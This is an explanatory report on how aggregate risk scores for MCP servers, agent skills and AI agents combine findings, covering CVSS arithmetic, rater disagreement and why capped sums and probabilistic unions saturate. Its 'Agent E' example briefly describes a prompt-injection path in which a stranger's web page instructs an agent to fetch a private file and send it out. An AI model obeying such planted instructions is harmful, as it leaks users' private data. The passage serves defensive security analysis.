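# Why aggregate risk scores for AI tools saturate, and how to combine findings better

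## What a system risk score is and what it is for

A system risk score is a single number or grade for the security risk of a whole AI system. Security companies, researchers and software marketplaces publish such scores for the programs that connect language models to files and websites, for the packages of instructions that AI agents load, for complete agents, and for the models inside them. A scanner or human assessor usually first lists findings, which are individual flaws or risky properties, and rates the severity of each from low to critical. A formula called the combining rule then turns these severities into one score.

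A system risk score lets a buyer or a security team compare many systems without reading a long report on each. It works less well for large systems. A server with a lot of code and many tools collects many findings, and some common rules for combining them push its score to the top of the scale, where a bad system looks the same as a much worse one.

### Servers, skills, agents and models

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The program passes the model's requests to tools, such as a file reader or an email client, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step.

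The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting such programs to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools (functions the model can execute), resources (data for the model or its user) and prompts (message templates) through this connection. Under the specification, developers should treat tools as arbitrary code execution and distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. Programmers fix the sequence of calls in an ordinary web application in advance, but an agent using MCP picks the sequence as it goes. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common coding flaw can therefore do damage well beyond the request that triggered it.

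An agent skill is a folder of instructions and, optionally, code that an agent loads for a kind of task. Under the Agent Skills format, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md. At startup the agent reads only the skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and may then run scripts from the folder. Anyone can write a skill, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) warns that a malicious one can direct the model to leak data or take actions the user never intended. A scanner has to examine both the English instructions and the code, because either can be harmful.

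Scores for whole agents and for models apply the same idea on a larger scale. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched a rating system for models in September 2025 that gives a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced its extension to MCP servers and agents, because rating only the model leaves much of a working system unexamined. Some products score smaller units, such as Harness' *MCP Risk Score*, which rates each tool separately. All of these differ from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates one software vulnerability from 0 to 10. Some schemes build on CVSS, such as AIVSS, which adds an uplift for an agent's capabilities.

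### From scan to verdict

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is an open-source scanner that examines the code of agent skills and produces a recommendation. It checks a skill's files for 64 patterns, including hidden instructions, access to passwords and calls that run arbitrary code. An optional second pass uses a language model to judge context and remove false alarms. The sample report covers a skill with three files, one of them a Python script. Line 23 of the script collects environment variables, where programs often keep access keys, and line 45 posts data to an outside server. The report rates both findings as high.

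Next comes the combining rule. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, and a multiplier of 1.3 applies to executable scripts. Two high findings make 50 points, and the multiplier raises them to 65. The result falls in the band from 51 to 80, which has the label High and the recommendation "DO NOT INSTALL". (The sample report prints 78, which the published points do not yield, but 78 belongs to the same band.)

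NVIDIA's list of patterns gives the second finding, transmission to an external address, a severity of medium. With that severity, the same skill gets 35 points, or 45.5 after the multiplier. This one change in severity is enough to soften the recommendation to "CAUTION".

Other schemes differ at every step. The pipeline in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) looks for capabilities, such as file access, network use and code execution, and adds up its weighted confidence in each. These findings aren't necessarily mistakes, since a file manager has to read files. *SkillTester* (2026) instead runs security tests on a skill, takes the percentage it passes in each of three groups, and averages the three, so higher scores are better. Only a score of 100 is labeled Pass, and by default anything below 80 is labeled Risky. The severity of a failed test doesn't affect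 the score, which therefore measures how consistently a skill passes rather than how much harm a failure could do.

Kumar and colleagues used a longer chain of steps to score 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python. They ran code analysers to find weaknesses and matched each one to public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack patterns. They then multiplied the catalogues' likelihood and impact ratings to get a risk index for each weakness. For each server, they took the root mean square of these indices, a kind of average that gives more weight to large values, and multiplied it by the logarithm of the number of findings. They rescaled the result and divided it into five bands. Of the 191 servers with at least one weakness, 47.6% were in the High band and 18.3% in Very High.

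### The decisions that use a score

People most often use a risk score to decide whether to install something. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* describes a public directory of more than 60,000 skills where the installer displays audit results and a risk level before it adds a skill, and where search results leave out skills that an audit has flagged as malicious. A typical record on skills.sh (2026) lists two medium issues for one skill, exposure to third-party content and a dependency that the skill fetches while it runs, and gives the skill an overall risk level of medium. To decide, the user needs a threshold that means the same thing for a small skill and a large one. A single score may not be enough, though. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that three scanners rarely flag the same skills, and they argue for several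 layers of control instead of a verdict from one scanner.

A security team that already runs hundreds of agents must instead decide what to fix first. Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* sets out a score for this purpose. Each type of risk in an agent adds 100 points if it is critical, 50 if high, 25 if medium and 10 if low. A total from 75 to 149 makes the agent High, and 150 or more makes it Critical. An agent with one critical risk (100 points) and an agent with three medium risks (75 points) are therefore both High, so a team that sorts by label loses the difference between their scores. For an agent that directs other agents, Palo Alto Networks adds the average score of those agents to the agent's own. An agent with 25 points that directs three agents with 70, 100 and 10 points gets 25 + 60 = 85.

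The last decision is whether to release the system. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* advises developers to block the release of a skill with any critical or high findings until someone fixes or formally accepts each one. This kind of rule is a gate, a condition that a system must meet regardless of its total score, so passing other checks cannot offset a critical flaw. Catteddu also reports that organisations use grades in procurement and governance, where a score becomes a target for the supplier.

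### Saturation, discrimination, calibration and gaming

Four terms describe how well or badly a score serves these decisions.

Risk scores saturate when systems with different levels of risk get the same or nearly the same score at the end of the scale. For example, a server with five critical flaws and one with fifty might both score 100 out of 100.

Discrimination is a score's ability to separate systems whose risk differs. For example, a score discriminates if it gives 10 to a tool that looks up the weather and 70 to a tool that runs any command a stranger sends.

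Calibration is agreement between a stated probability and how often the event happens. If an assessor gives each of 100 servers a 20% chance of a break-in within a year, attackers should break into about 20 of them.

Gaming means improving a score without reducing the risk it represents. For example, a developer might rename a function so that a keyword rule no longer matches it, which improves the score even though the code behaves the same.

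A score can have good calibration or good discrimination without having both. If attackers break into 20% of servers each year, an assessor who gives every server a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish riskier servers from safer ones. Another assessor might rank every server correctly but state half the true probability each time. A team deciding which servers to repair first can use the second assessor's scores but not the first's. An insurer setting a price needs accurate probabilities.

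When scores saturate, they no longer separate systems at one end of the scale, and this can happen at the bottom as well as the top. Kumar and colleagues noticed that if they stretched their scores evenly from 0 to 100, a few servers with extreme results would squeeze all the others into a narrow band near 0. They took logarithms first to spread the servers out. But the least risky server in the sample still scores 0 and the riskiest scores 100, so "High" describes a server's position between those two, not the chance of an attack.

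### What arithmetic the numbers allow

A combining rule does arithmetic on severities, and whether the arithmetic makes sense depends on what the numbers mean. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information, and allowed on each scale only those statistics that survive the changes. (A fourth type, the nominal scale, uses numbers merely as names.)

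| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example | Harmless changes | Arithmetic allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Comparison, highest value, median |
| Interval | Order and equal steps | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also differences and means |
| Ratio | Order, equal steps and a true zero | Mass in kilograms | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios, such as "twice as much" |

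Counts and probabilities have even stricter scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that Stevens later called these scales absolute because their unit is fixed, so transforming the numbers in any way changes what they mean.

Severity labels are ordinal, so critical is worse than high, but by an unspecified amount. Suppose an assessor codes low to critical as 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adds up the codes. A system with one critical and one low finding gets 5, and a system with two high findings gets 6, so the second looks riskier. If the codes are instead 1, 5, 15 and 40, which keep the same order, the totals become 41 and 30, and the first system looks riskier even though the findings are the same. A rule that takes only the worst finding ranks the first system higher under both codings, because it uses only the order of the labels.

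Comparing summed severities between systems with different numbers of findings requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero as well as equal steps. On an interval scale, which has equal steps but no true zero, adding 10 to every severity doesn't change what the scores mean, but it raises the total by 300 for a system with 30 findings and by 20 for a system with two. Fortinet's *Appendix D*, which describes the scores of a cloud security product, explicitly assumes that one vulnerability with a score of 10 is as alarming as ten vulnerabilities with a score of 1. Most schemes make a similar assumption without stating it.

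The Skill Agentic Risk Score is a good example. As *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) defines it, a language model rates a skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: instruction fidelity risk (IFR), data gravity (DG), action irreversibility (AI), blast radius (BR) and chain amplification (CA). The score is

(2·IFR + 1.5·DG + 1.5·AI + 2·BR + 2·CA) / 2.7,

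which runs from 0 to 10, and a skill with 7.0 or more counts as malicious. A skill named windows-control, with ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 3, gets 21.5 / 2.7, or about 8.0. The formula treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. On data gravity, level 0 means public data and level 3 means things like health records and private keys, and nothing in those descriptions makes the steps between them equal.

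*SkillVetBench* (2026) defends the same score on the grounds that the five ratings tend to rise and fall together across malicious skills, so moderate changes to the weights hardly affect the ranking. It says the score should be used mainly for ranking and triage. Stevens also conceded that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, and warned only that they are in error to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. However, a ranking that holds when the dimensions are reweighted may still change when the levels are spaced differently, and a cut-off at 7.0 needs more than a stable ranking to justify it.

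### Five example systems

This report compares combining rules on the same five invented systems. The points for each finding are also illustrative. Dividing a finding's points by 100 gives the probability that an attacker succeeds through that one finding within some fixed period, such as a year.

| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per finding | 40 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
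| Probability per finding | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Server A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Server C | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Server D | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Agent E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any set of points determines how many findings of one severity it takes to outweigh a more severe one. Here three high findings outweigh one critical finding, 45 to 40. A designer can prevent this, but only with much wider gaps between the points. *SkillDRE* (2026), which scores skills by their high, medium and low findings, derives the gaps required. One high finding must be worth more than the largest possible total from all medium and low findings, and one medium finding must be worth more than the largest possible total from low ones. For a system with up to 10 medium and 20 low findings, and 1 point for each low one, a medium finding would need at least 21 points and a high one at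 least 231. The illustrative points are closer to commercial practice, since three high findings also outweigh a critical one under both NVIDIA's and Palo Alto Networks' rules.

Reasonable assessors could disagree about whether server A, with one grave flaw, is riskier than server B, with eight moderate ones. Comparing servers C and D requires no such judgement, because D has the same mix of findings as C but five times as many of each. A score that discriminates between servers should therefore be clearly higher for D. Their totals of 36 and 180 findings are realistic, since Kumar and colleagues counted 15,962 findings in 191 servers, an average of about 84.

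Agent E has three tools. One reads private files, one reads web pages written by strangers, and one sends messages to the outside. A scanner that checks each tool separately finds no flaws, but a stranger's page could contain instructions to fetch a private file and send it out.

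## What the severity of a single finding can and cannot tell you

The points in the five example systems come from severity labels, and in software security such labels usually stand for ranges of CVSS scores. FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. In version 3.1, released in 2019, an assessor makes eight choices to describe a vulnerability, and a formula converts them into a base score from 0 to 10.

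| Metric | What the assessor decides | Options and their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack works at will | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if scope changes) |
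| User interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component's security boundary | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness and uptime the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

### From eight choices to one number

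Suppose a tool on an MCP server runs any command sent to it over the network. An attacker needs no account and no help from a user. They can read and change everything on the server and shut it down, but they cannot reach any other system through it. The calculation has four steps.

1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.
2. The impact term is 1 − (1−C)(1−I)(1−A), here 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915.
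3. With unchanged scope, impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87.
4. The sum is 9.76. The formula caps it at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, which gives 9.8.

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical, so this flaw is Critical.

If the attacker can also reach systems beyond the server, the scope changes. Impact then becomes 7.52(x − 0.029) − 3.25(x − 0.02)¹⁵, where x is the impact term, and the formula multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before applying the cap.

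### How the scale flattens near the top

The impact term cannot exceed 1, and each additional loss closes only part of the remaining gap to 1. The next table uses the easy attack from the example and varies the damage.

| Total losses among C, I and A | Impact term | Score, scope unchanged | Score, scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One | 0.560 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Two | 0.806 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
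| Three | 0.915 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The first total loss adds 0.56 to the impact term, the second 0.25 and the third 0.11. A partial loss of availability adds 0.22 on its own, but 0.04 if the attacker can already read and change everything. When scope changes, two total losses come to 10.42 and three to 10.73, and the cap reduces both to 10.0. A single finding can therefore saturate before any rule combines it with others.

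Users of CVSS can't get around this by giving more weight to the impacts that matter most to them. Version 3.1 has optional environmental metrics that let a hospital, for example, give confidentiality a weight of 1.5, but they cap the impact term at 0.915. A flaw that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability almost reaches that cap without the extra weight, so adding it leaves the score unchanged, as FIRST acknowledges.

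The scale is also coarse. The eight metrics allow 2,592 combinations (4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3), but a scale from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1 has 101 values, so on average about 26 combinations share each value. The Low rating covers 39 of these values and Critical covers 11.

Real vulnerabilities cluster even more than this suggests. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, counted the combinations among 73,446 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The most common was the one in the example, which scores 9.8 and accounted for 9,979 entries, or 14%. Another 13% had one of five combinations that all score 7.5. In three of these, an easy attack lets the attacker either read everything, change everything or shut the system down. In the other two, a harder attack allows all three. A security team therefore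 can't tell from a score of 7.5 alone whether a vulnerability could cause a data leak or an outage.

### Where the formula came from

FIRST fitted the formula to expert judgement. Its CVSS working group described real vulnerabilities using the eight metrics and gave each a severity level. The group then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the constants until the scores matched those levels as closely as possible. No set of constants worked for every combination of metrics, because correcting one score pushed others further off, so the group accepted deviations of up to 0.5 points. In FIRST's example, a combination that the experts consider high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, a range that includes parts of Medium and Critical.

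In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring and colleagues objected that nobody had justified this formula with evidence or theory. As Mell and colleagues summarise the argument, the assessor's choices are ordinal, so they rank a network attack as worse than a local one without stating by how much. But the formula assigns them numbers, such as 0.85 and 0.55, and multiplies these by the numbers for unrelated properties. Spring and colleagues compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Others have asked why the formula contains a fifteenth power, which the specification doesn't explain.

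Jonathan Spring, the critique's lead author, then helped test the formula for NIST IR 8409, a report that Mell and colleagues published through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The team selected the 66 combinations that cover 90% of the NVD entries. Twelve members of the CVSS working group compared them in pairs, judging whether one was equal to, worse than or much worse than the other. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one with 16 levels. The researchers then looked for the set of scores that fits this ranking and is closest to the real CVSS scores. The CVSS scores differed from this set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 were in the right band.

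This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions about common flaws. The test couldn't show whether those opinions match the damage attackers do, because all twelve raters were maintainers who also co-wrote the report. Nobody had formally tested the other 2,430 combinations with a score above zero. The method is also a weak test of the distances between scores, since many sets of scores fit the same ranking and the researchers chose the one closest to CVSS.

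Mell and colleagues accept much of the critique. They agree that this kind of arithmetic is invalid in most cases, and defend the scores only for ranking vulnerabilities by severity. In their view, a security team can ignore how the formula works as long as the ranking is right.

### Version 4.0 and the ranking by experts

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the formula with a ranked table. It has more metrics, including optional ones for threats and for the user's environment, and allows about 15 million combinations. The working group sorted these into 270 groups of similar severity, one for each combination of how easily an attacker can reach the flaw (3 levels), what conditions the attack needs (2), the damage to the vulnerable system and how important that system is to its owner (5), the damage to other systems (3), and how far attackers have got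 in exploiting the flaw (3).

Experts compared these groups with each other, and the working group turned the comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the working group turned this ranking into scores. Five of its more than 30 members marked where the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical should lie, and the working group averaged their answers. It then fitted the groups in each band into that band's existing score range, so every Critical group, for example, got a score from 9.0 to 10.0.

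The table holds the score of the worst combination in each group, and the calculator interpolates to give milder combinations slightly lower scores. Suppose a group has a score of 8.0 and the next group down on one property has 7.0. A combination a quarter of the way down on that property gets a deduction of 0.25 for it. The calculator averages the deductions for each property and subtracts the result from 8.0.

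The new method addresses part of the 2021 critique, because the order now comes directly from expert comparisons and anyone can look up how FIRST obtained it. The distances between scores are still hard to interpret. A larger gap in Elo points means an expert is more likely to consider the higher group more severe. But FIRST kept the old bands so that scores would remain compatible, and scaled each band separately, so a step of 0.1 within Critical doesn't necessarily represent the same Elo gap as a step of 0.1 within Low.

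The top of the scale is also still crowded, and Critical has the same 11 values as before. A flaw that exposes all data and lets an attacker change it gets the same damage level whether or not the attacker can also shut the system down, so the outage affects only the small deduction within the group. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, uses the groups as decision tables that lead to a severity label, without a numerical score.

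### How much raters disagree

Both versions depend on choices that assessors often make differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common vulnerabilities under version 3.1. The users disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for widespread types of flaw such as cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser.

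These disagreements can change the severity band. For example, suppose anyone can exploit a flaw of this type over the network without an account, causing partial loss of confidentiality and integrity. The flaw scores 5.4 if the assessor decides that the victim must click on something and that scope is unchanged. It scores 6.1 if scope is changed, and 7.2 if scope is changed and no click is needed, which moves it from Medium to High.

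Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. The share of ratings that changed may be much lower, because each participant in the main survey rated four vulnerabilities. If all 59 rated four again and each rating had the same independent chance q of changing, then 1 − (1 − q)⁴ = 0.68, so q is about 25%. That is still a high chance of the same person later picking a different label, given that the score is printed to one decimal place.

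The maintainers of CVSS also disagree with one another. In the test by Mell and colleagues, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of pairs on average, and for 14.4% they disagreed about which flaw was worse. One expert repeated the whole exercise and contradicted their own earlier answers on 27.9% of pairs. The merged ranking still came out well because combining twelve people's answers cancels many individual errors. An organisation that relies on one person's rating, or one scanner's, doesn't get this benefit.

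Using more experienced raters might not help much. Wunder and colleagues found that whether a rating was correct depended more on the metric than on the rater's work experience or knowledge of the documentation. FIRST dropped the scope metric in CVSS 4.0 and now has assessors rate damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. This may reduce one source of disagreement, but assessors must still decide where one system ends and the next begins.

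Participants also gave inconsistent ratings to security deficiencies, such as a server that reveals which software it runs, and some commented on whether CVSS suits such cases. Many findings about AI tools, such as a tool's ability to read files, likewise don't involve a bug. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful for assessing vulnerabilities.

### Severity without exploitation

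Howland makes a different complaint, that CVSS scores have no link to exploitation. Attackers may ignore a flaw with a high score and use one with a lower score every day. Version 3.1 has an optional metric for this, exploit code maturity, but it hardly changes the score. If no exploit exists, the formula multiplies the base score by 0.91, so a flaw with a score of 9.8 drops to 9.0 and is still Critical. FIRST gave the equivalent metric more influence in version 4.0, partly because of complaints that many scores were too high. EPSS, a separate system, estimates the chance of exploitation.

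FIRST's main defence is that CVSS was never a measure of risk. The user guide says that base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". A base score describes the reasonable worst case and assumes the attacker has already found the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends that organisations add information about current threats and their own systems, which brings the score closer to a measure of risk.

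This is a fair reply to people who blame CVSS for failing to predict attacks, but it doesn't help those who calculate system risk scores from base scores, which FIRST warns against. FIRST's advice is also hard for them to follow. The operators of a public directory of MCP servers can't know whether a user will run a server on a test machine or next to payroll records, so only the user can supply the environmental metrics. Version 4.0 also treats missing information as the worst case. If nobody fills in the threat metric, the calculator scores the flaw as if attackers were already exploiting it.

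### Who issues the scores now

A flaw can receive a CVSS score without a specialist having studied it, though many readers assume one has. The developers of curl, a tool and library for internet transfers with more than twenty billion installations, refuse to issue CVSS scores. They instead publish one of four severity labels, based on their knowledge of the code and how people use it. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes a flaw that the project had labelled low. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which fills in missing scores in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gave it 9.1, or Critical. Stenberg got 5.3 from the CVSS calculator and submitted a correction urging CISA to lower the score at least that far. Within ninety minutes CISA had changed it to 3.4.

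Several readers replied that the mistake was CISA's, not CVSS's. A member of the CVSS working group conceded that making one assessment for all platforms is difficult, and said the group was discussing guidance for scoring each platform separately. Stenberg's deeper objection is that no single score, even a carefully calculated one, can suit every installation of such widely used software. MCP servers and agent skills have the same problem, because their developers don't know which agents will load them or what else those agents can do.

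Independent scores are also becoming scarcer. NIST, which runs the NVD, long aimed to analyse every entry in the catalogue and add details such as a severity score. It gave up this aim in April 2026 because the number of entries had grown too fast. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST no longer routinely adds its own score if the organisation that registered a vulnerability has already scored it, The Hacker News (2026) reported. That organisation is often the product's own developer. It may know the code best, as curl's developers do, but users will now miss disagreements they could once see by comparing its score with NIST's.

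The system is likely to change again. In August, NIST asked for public input on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA also has a new framework for the catalogue from November (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*).

### What these defects do to a combining rule

A combining rule can't restore information that its inputs leave out. Suppose a flaw in one server exposes a test database and a flaw in another exposes patient records. If both flaws have a base score of 9.8, they contribute equally to any system score that uses only base scores.

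The crowding at 9.8 is a particular problem for rules that report the worst finding. If a server had 20 vulnerabilities drawn at random from the entries Mell and colleagues counted, the chance that at least one had the most common combination would be 1 − (1 − 0.136)²⁰, or about 95%. A real server's flaws are not random draws, but the calculation shows why many large systems would have nearly the same worst score.

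Rules that add or average scores depend on the distances between scores, and neither the 2022 test nor the Elo ranking validates those distances. These rules are also sensitive to disagreements between raters. In the example systems, server A has one critical finding worth 40 points, and server B has eight medium findings that also total 40. Suppose A's finding is the command flaw with a score of 9.8, and a second assessor decides that a user must first approve the command. The score falls to 8.8, the label changes from Critical to High, and the points drop from 40 to 15. Server A now looks much safer than server B because of one debatable choice.

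In a longer list, such as server D's 180 findings, independent errors partly cancel when a rule adds up the ratings. But if an assessor picks the worst option whenever a description is vague, the errors all push the ratings upward and don't cancel. A rule that takes only the worst finding doesn't benefit from cancellation, because it selects the highest rating, which in a long list is often too high.

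Some rules for combining findings need probabilities, but a CVSS base score doesn't give the probability of a successful attack, because it doesn't account for whether anyone will attempt one. Dividing a score of 7.5 by 10 therefore doesn't give a 75% chance of a successful attack. Treating two such scores as probabilities would give a combined probability of 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 94%, without anyone having estimated how likely either attack is.

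## Why capped sums and probabilistic unions reach the top of the scale

Server D has five times as many findings of each kind as server C, but two common combining rules give the two servers the same or nearly the same score. The capped sum adds severity points and cuts off the total at a maximum. The probabilistic union treats each severity as a probability and calculates the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Both rules have an upper limit, and neither lowers a score when a scanner reports another finding, which is enough to cause saturation.

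### Why a bounded score runs out of room

Suppose a score runs from 0 to 100 and never falls when a scanner adds a finding. If every finding must raise the score by at least d points, n findings raise it by at least n × d. This total cannot exceed 100, so n is at most 100/d. If the minimum is one point, at most 100 findings can raise the score, but server D has 180.

The argument holds for any formula. If a designer considers a step of d points meaningful, at most 100/d findings can move the score by that much or more. In a long enough list, almost all findings must therefore move it by less than d.

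Assigning fewer points to each finding only delays saturation. Server D's findings add up to 1,050 points, so a designer could divide all points by 10.5 to bring its total down to the limit of 100. Server C would then get 20, and servers A and B would get 3.8 each, which makes a server with a 40% chance of a break-in look almost harmless. Any server with more points than D would still reach the limit. To avoid saturation entirely, a score must either have no upper limit or be able to fall when a scanner adds a finding, as an average can.

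### The capped sum

With the points from the example systems, the totals are:

- Server A: 1 × 40 = 40
- Server B: 8 × 5 = 40
- Server C: 2 × 40 + 4 × 15 + 10 × 5 + 20 × 1 = 210
- Server D: 10 × 40 + 20 × 15 + 50 × 5 + 100 × 1 = 1,050

The rule cuts both C and D to 100, and nobody can recover the original totals from that number.

Because of the cut-off, a developer can also fix serious flaws without changing the score. If C's developer fixes one of its two critical flaws, the total falls from 210 to 170 and the score stays at 100. Fixing both critical flaws and two of the four high ones lowers the total to exactly 100, so the score is still 100. D's developer could fix every critical, high and medium flaw and still score 100, because the remaining 100 low findings add up to 100.

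### The probabilistic union

If attacks are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. The union, which is the chance that at least one attack succeeds, is 1 minus this product. For server C, the product is 0.60² × 0.85⁴ × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.99²⁰ = 0.092, so the union is 0.908.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
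| Total points | 40 | 40 | 210 | 1,050 |
| Capped sum | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Union | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.908 | 0.99999 |
| Intensity (next section) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 2.39 | 11.93 |

Server B now scores lower than A. Its eight 5% chances add up to 40%, but two or more attacks would sometimes succeed in the same year, and the union counts that year only once.

Each critical finding closes 40% of the remaining gap between the score and 1. The first adds 0.40, the second 0.24, the third 0.14 and the tenth 0.004. The impact term in CVSS also flattens because it uses the same formula.

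Unlike the capped sum, the union only approaches its limit, unless a single finding has a probability of 1. Servers C and D therefore have different scores in principle, but rounding can remove the difference. A product that displays whole percentages shows 100% for any score of 99.5% or more. Reaching 99.5% takes 11 critical findings, or about 80 findings in C's mix, which is slightly fewer than Kumar and colleagues found per server. Even without this rounding, a computer using the standard 64-bit number format stores the union as exactly 1 for a server with a little over three times as many findings as D.

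A repair lowers the score noticeably in the middle of the scale but barely near the top. Fixing one critical flaw lowers C's union from 0.908 to 0.847, but the same repair lowers D's only from 0.999993 to 0.999989.

### The intensity scale

Taking logarithms turns the union's product into a sum. A finding with probability p has intensity −ln(1 − p), which is 0.5108 for a critical finding, 0.1625 for a high one, 0.0513 for a medium one and 0.0101 for a low one. Adding up the intensities of each server's findings gives 2.39 for server C and 11.93 for server D, exactly five times as much.

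So the union contains the same information as an uncapped sum and loses it only in the last step, which converts the total intensity into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−intensity). This conversion hardly changes small values (an intensity of 0.0101 becomes a probability of 0.01), but it squeezes everything above an intensity of 5 into the top 0.7% of the scale.

If successful attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, intensity is the expected number of them in the period. In the illustrative figures, this is about 2.4 a year for server C and about 12 for server D, whereas the union gives only the chance of at least one. Fixing a critical flaw lowers the intensity by the same amount, 0.51, on either server. Like the union, intensity assumes that findings are independent, but related flaws often are not.

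### Why a different formula doesn't help

A designer might hope to find a better formula that keeps the fixed scale and avoids both kinds of flattening. A theorem set out in Marichal's *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) rules this out for a large family of rules. It covers any rule for combining two scores that meets five conditions:

- A small change in severity causes only a small change in the result.
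- A higher severity never lowers the result.
- The grouping of the findings doesn't matter, so a scanner can combine them one at a time or in batches.
- A finding at the very bottom of the scale changes nothing.
- Two equal findings count for more than one, except at the ends of the scale.

Every such rule uses some increasing function f to convert each severity into points, adds the points, caps the total at the value of f for the top of the scale, and converts the result back into a severity. With relabelled severities, the rule is a capped sum if that value is finite and a probabilistic union if it is infinite.

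The theorem is usually named after Ling, who proved it in *Representation of associative functions* (1965). Marichal notes that it also follows from earlier results on topological semigroups, a branch of algebra, but credits Ling with an elementary proof that treats both cases together.

In *Triangular norms. Position paper III*, Klement, Mesiar and Pap give a full proof for the mirror-image rules, in which 1 rather than 0 is the neutral value. They build the point scale by counting. They fix a reference value, find the value that yields the reference when combined with itself n times, and use this as a unit for measuring all other values. They also show that f is unique apart from the choice of unit. For the union, f is the intensity, so no other continuous scale turns the union into addition.

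Without the condition that two equal findings count for more than one, the theorem also allows the maximum, which is the score of the worst finding alone, and mixtures that behave like the maximum on parts of the scale. The maximum gives servers A, C and D the same score of 0.40. The theorem doesn't cover averages, which violate the grouping condition, or the rule by Kumar and colleagues, which uses the number of findings directly.

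### How published rules treat the example servers

MCPScanner's *The Test Matrix* describes a service that runs 27 checks on a live MCP server. The service starts at 100 and subtracts 40 points for each critical finding, 15 for each high, 5 for each medium and 1 for each low, stopping at 0. The example systems use the same points, so this score is 100 minus their capped sum. MCPScanner justifies the heavy weights by noting that MCP servers run with privileged access. The letter grades saturate before the scores do, because any server that loses more than 50 points gets an F.

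cc_audit's *scoring.rs*, a file from an open-source audit tool, adds 40, 20, 10 and 5 points and cuts the total off at 100. The developers treat the cut-off as intended behaviour, and one of their automated tests checks that three critical findings score exactly 100. The program also reports the points for each severity separately and without a cap, so a user who opens the breakdown can see 80 critical points for server C and 400 for server D.

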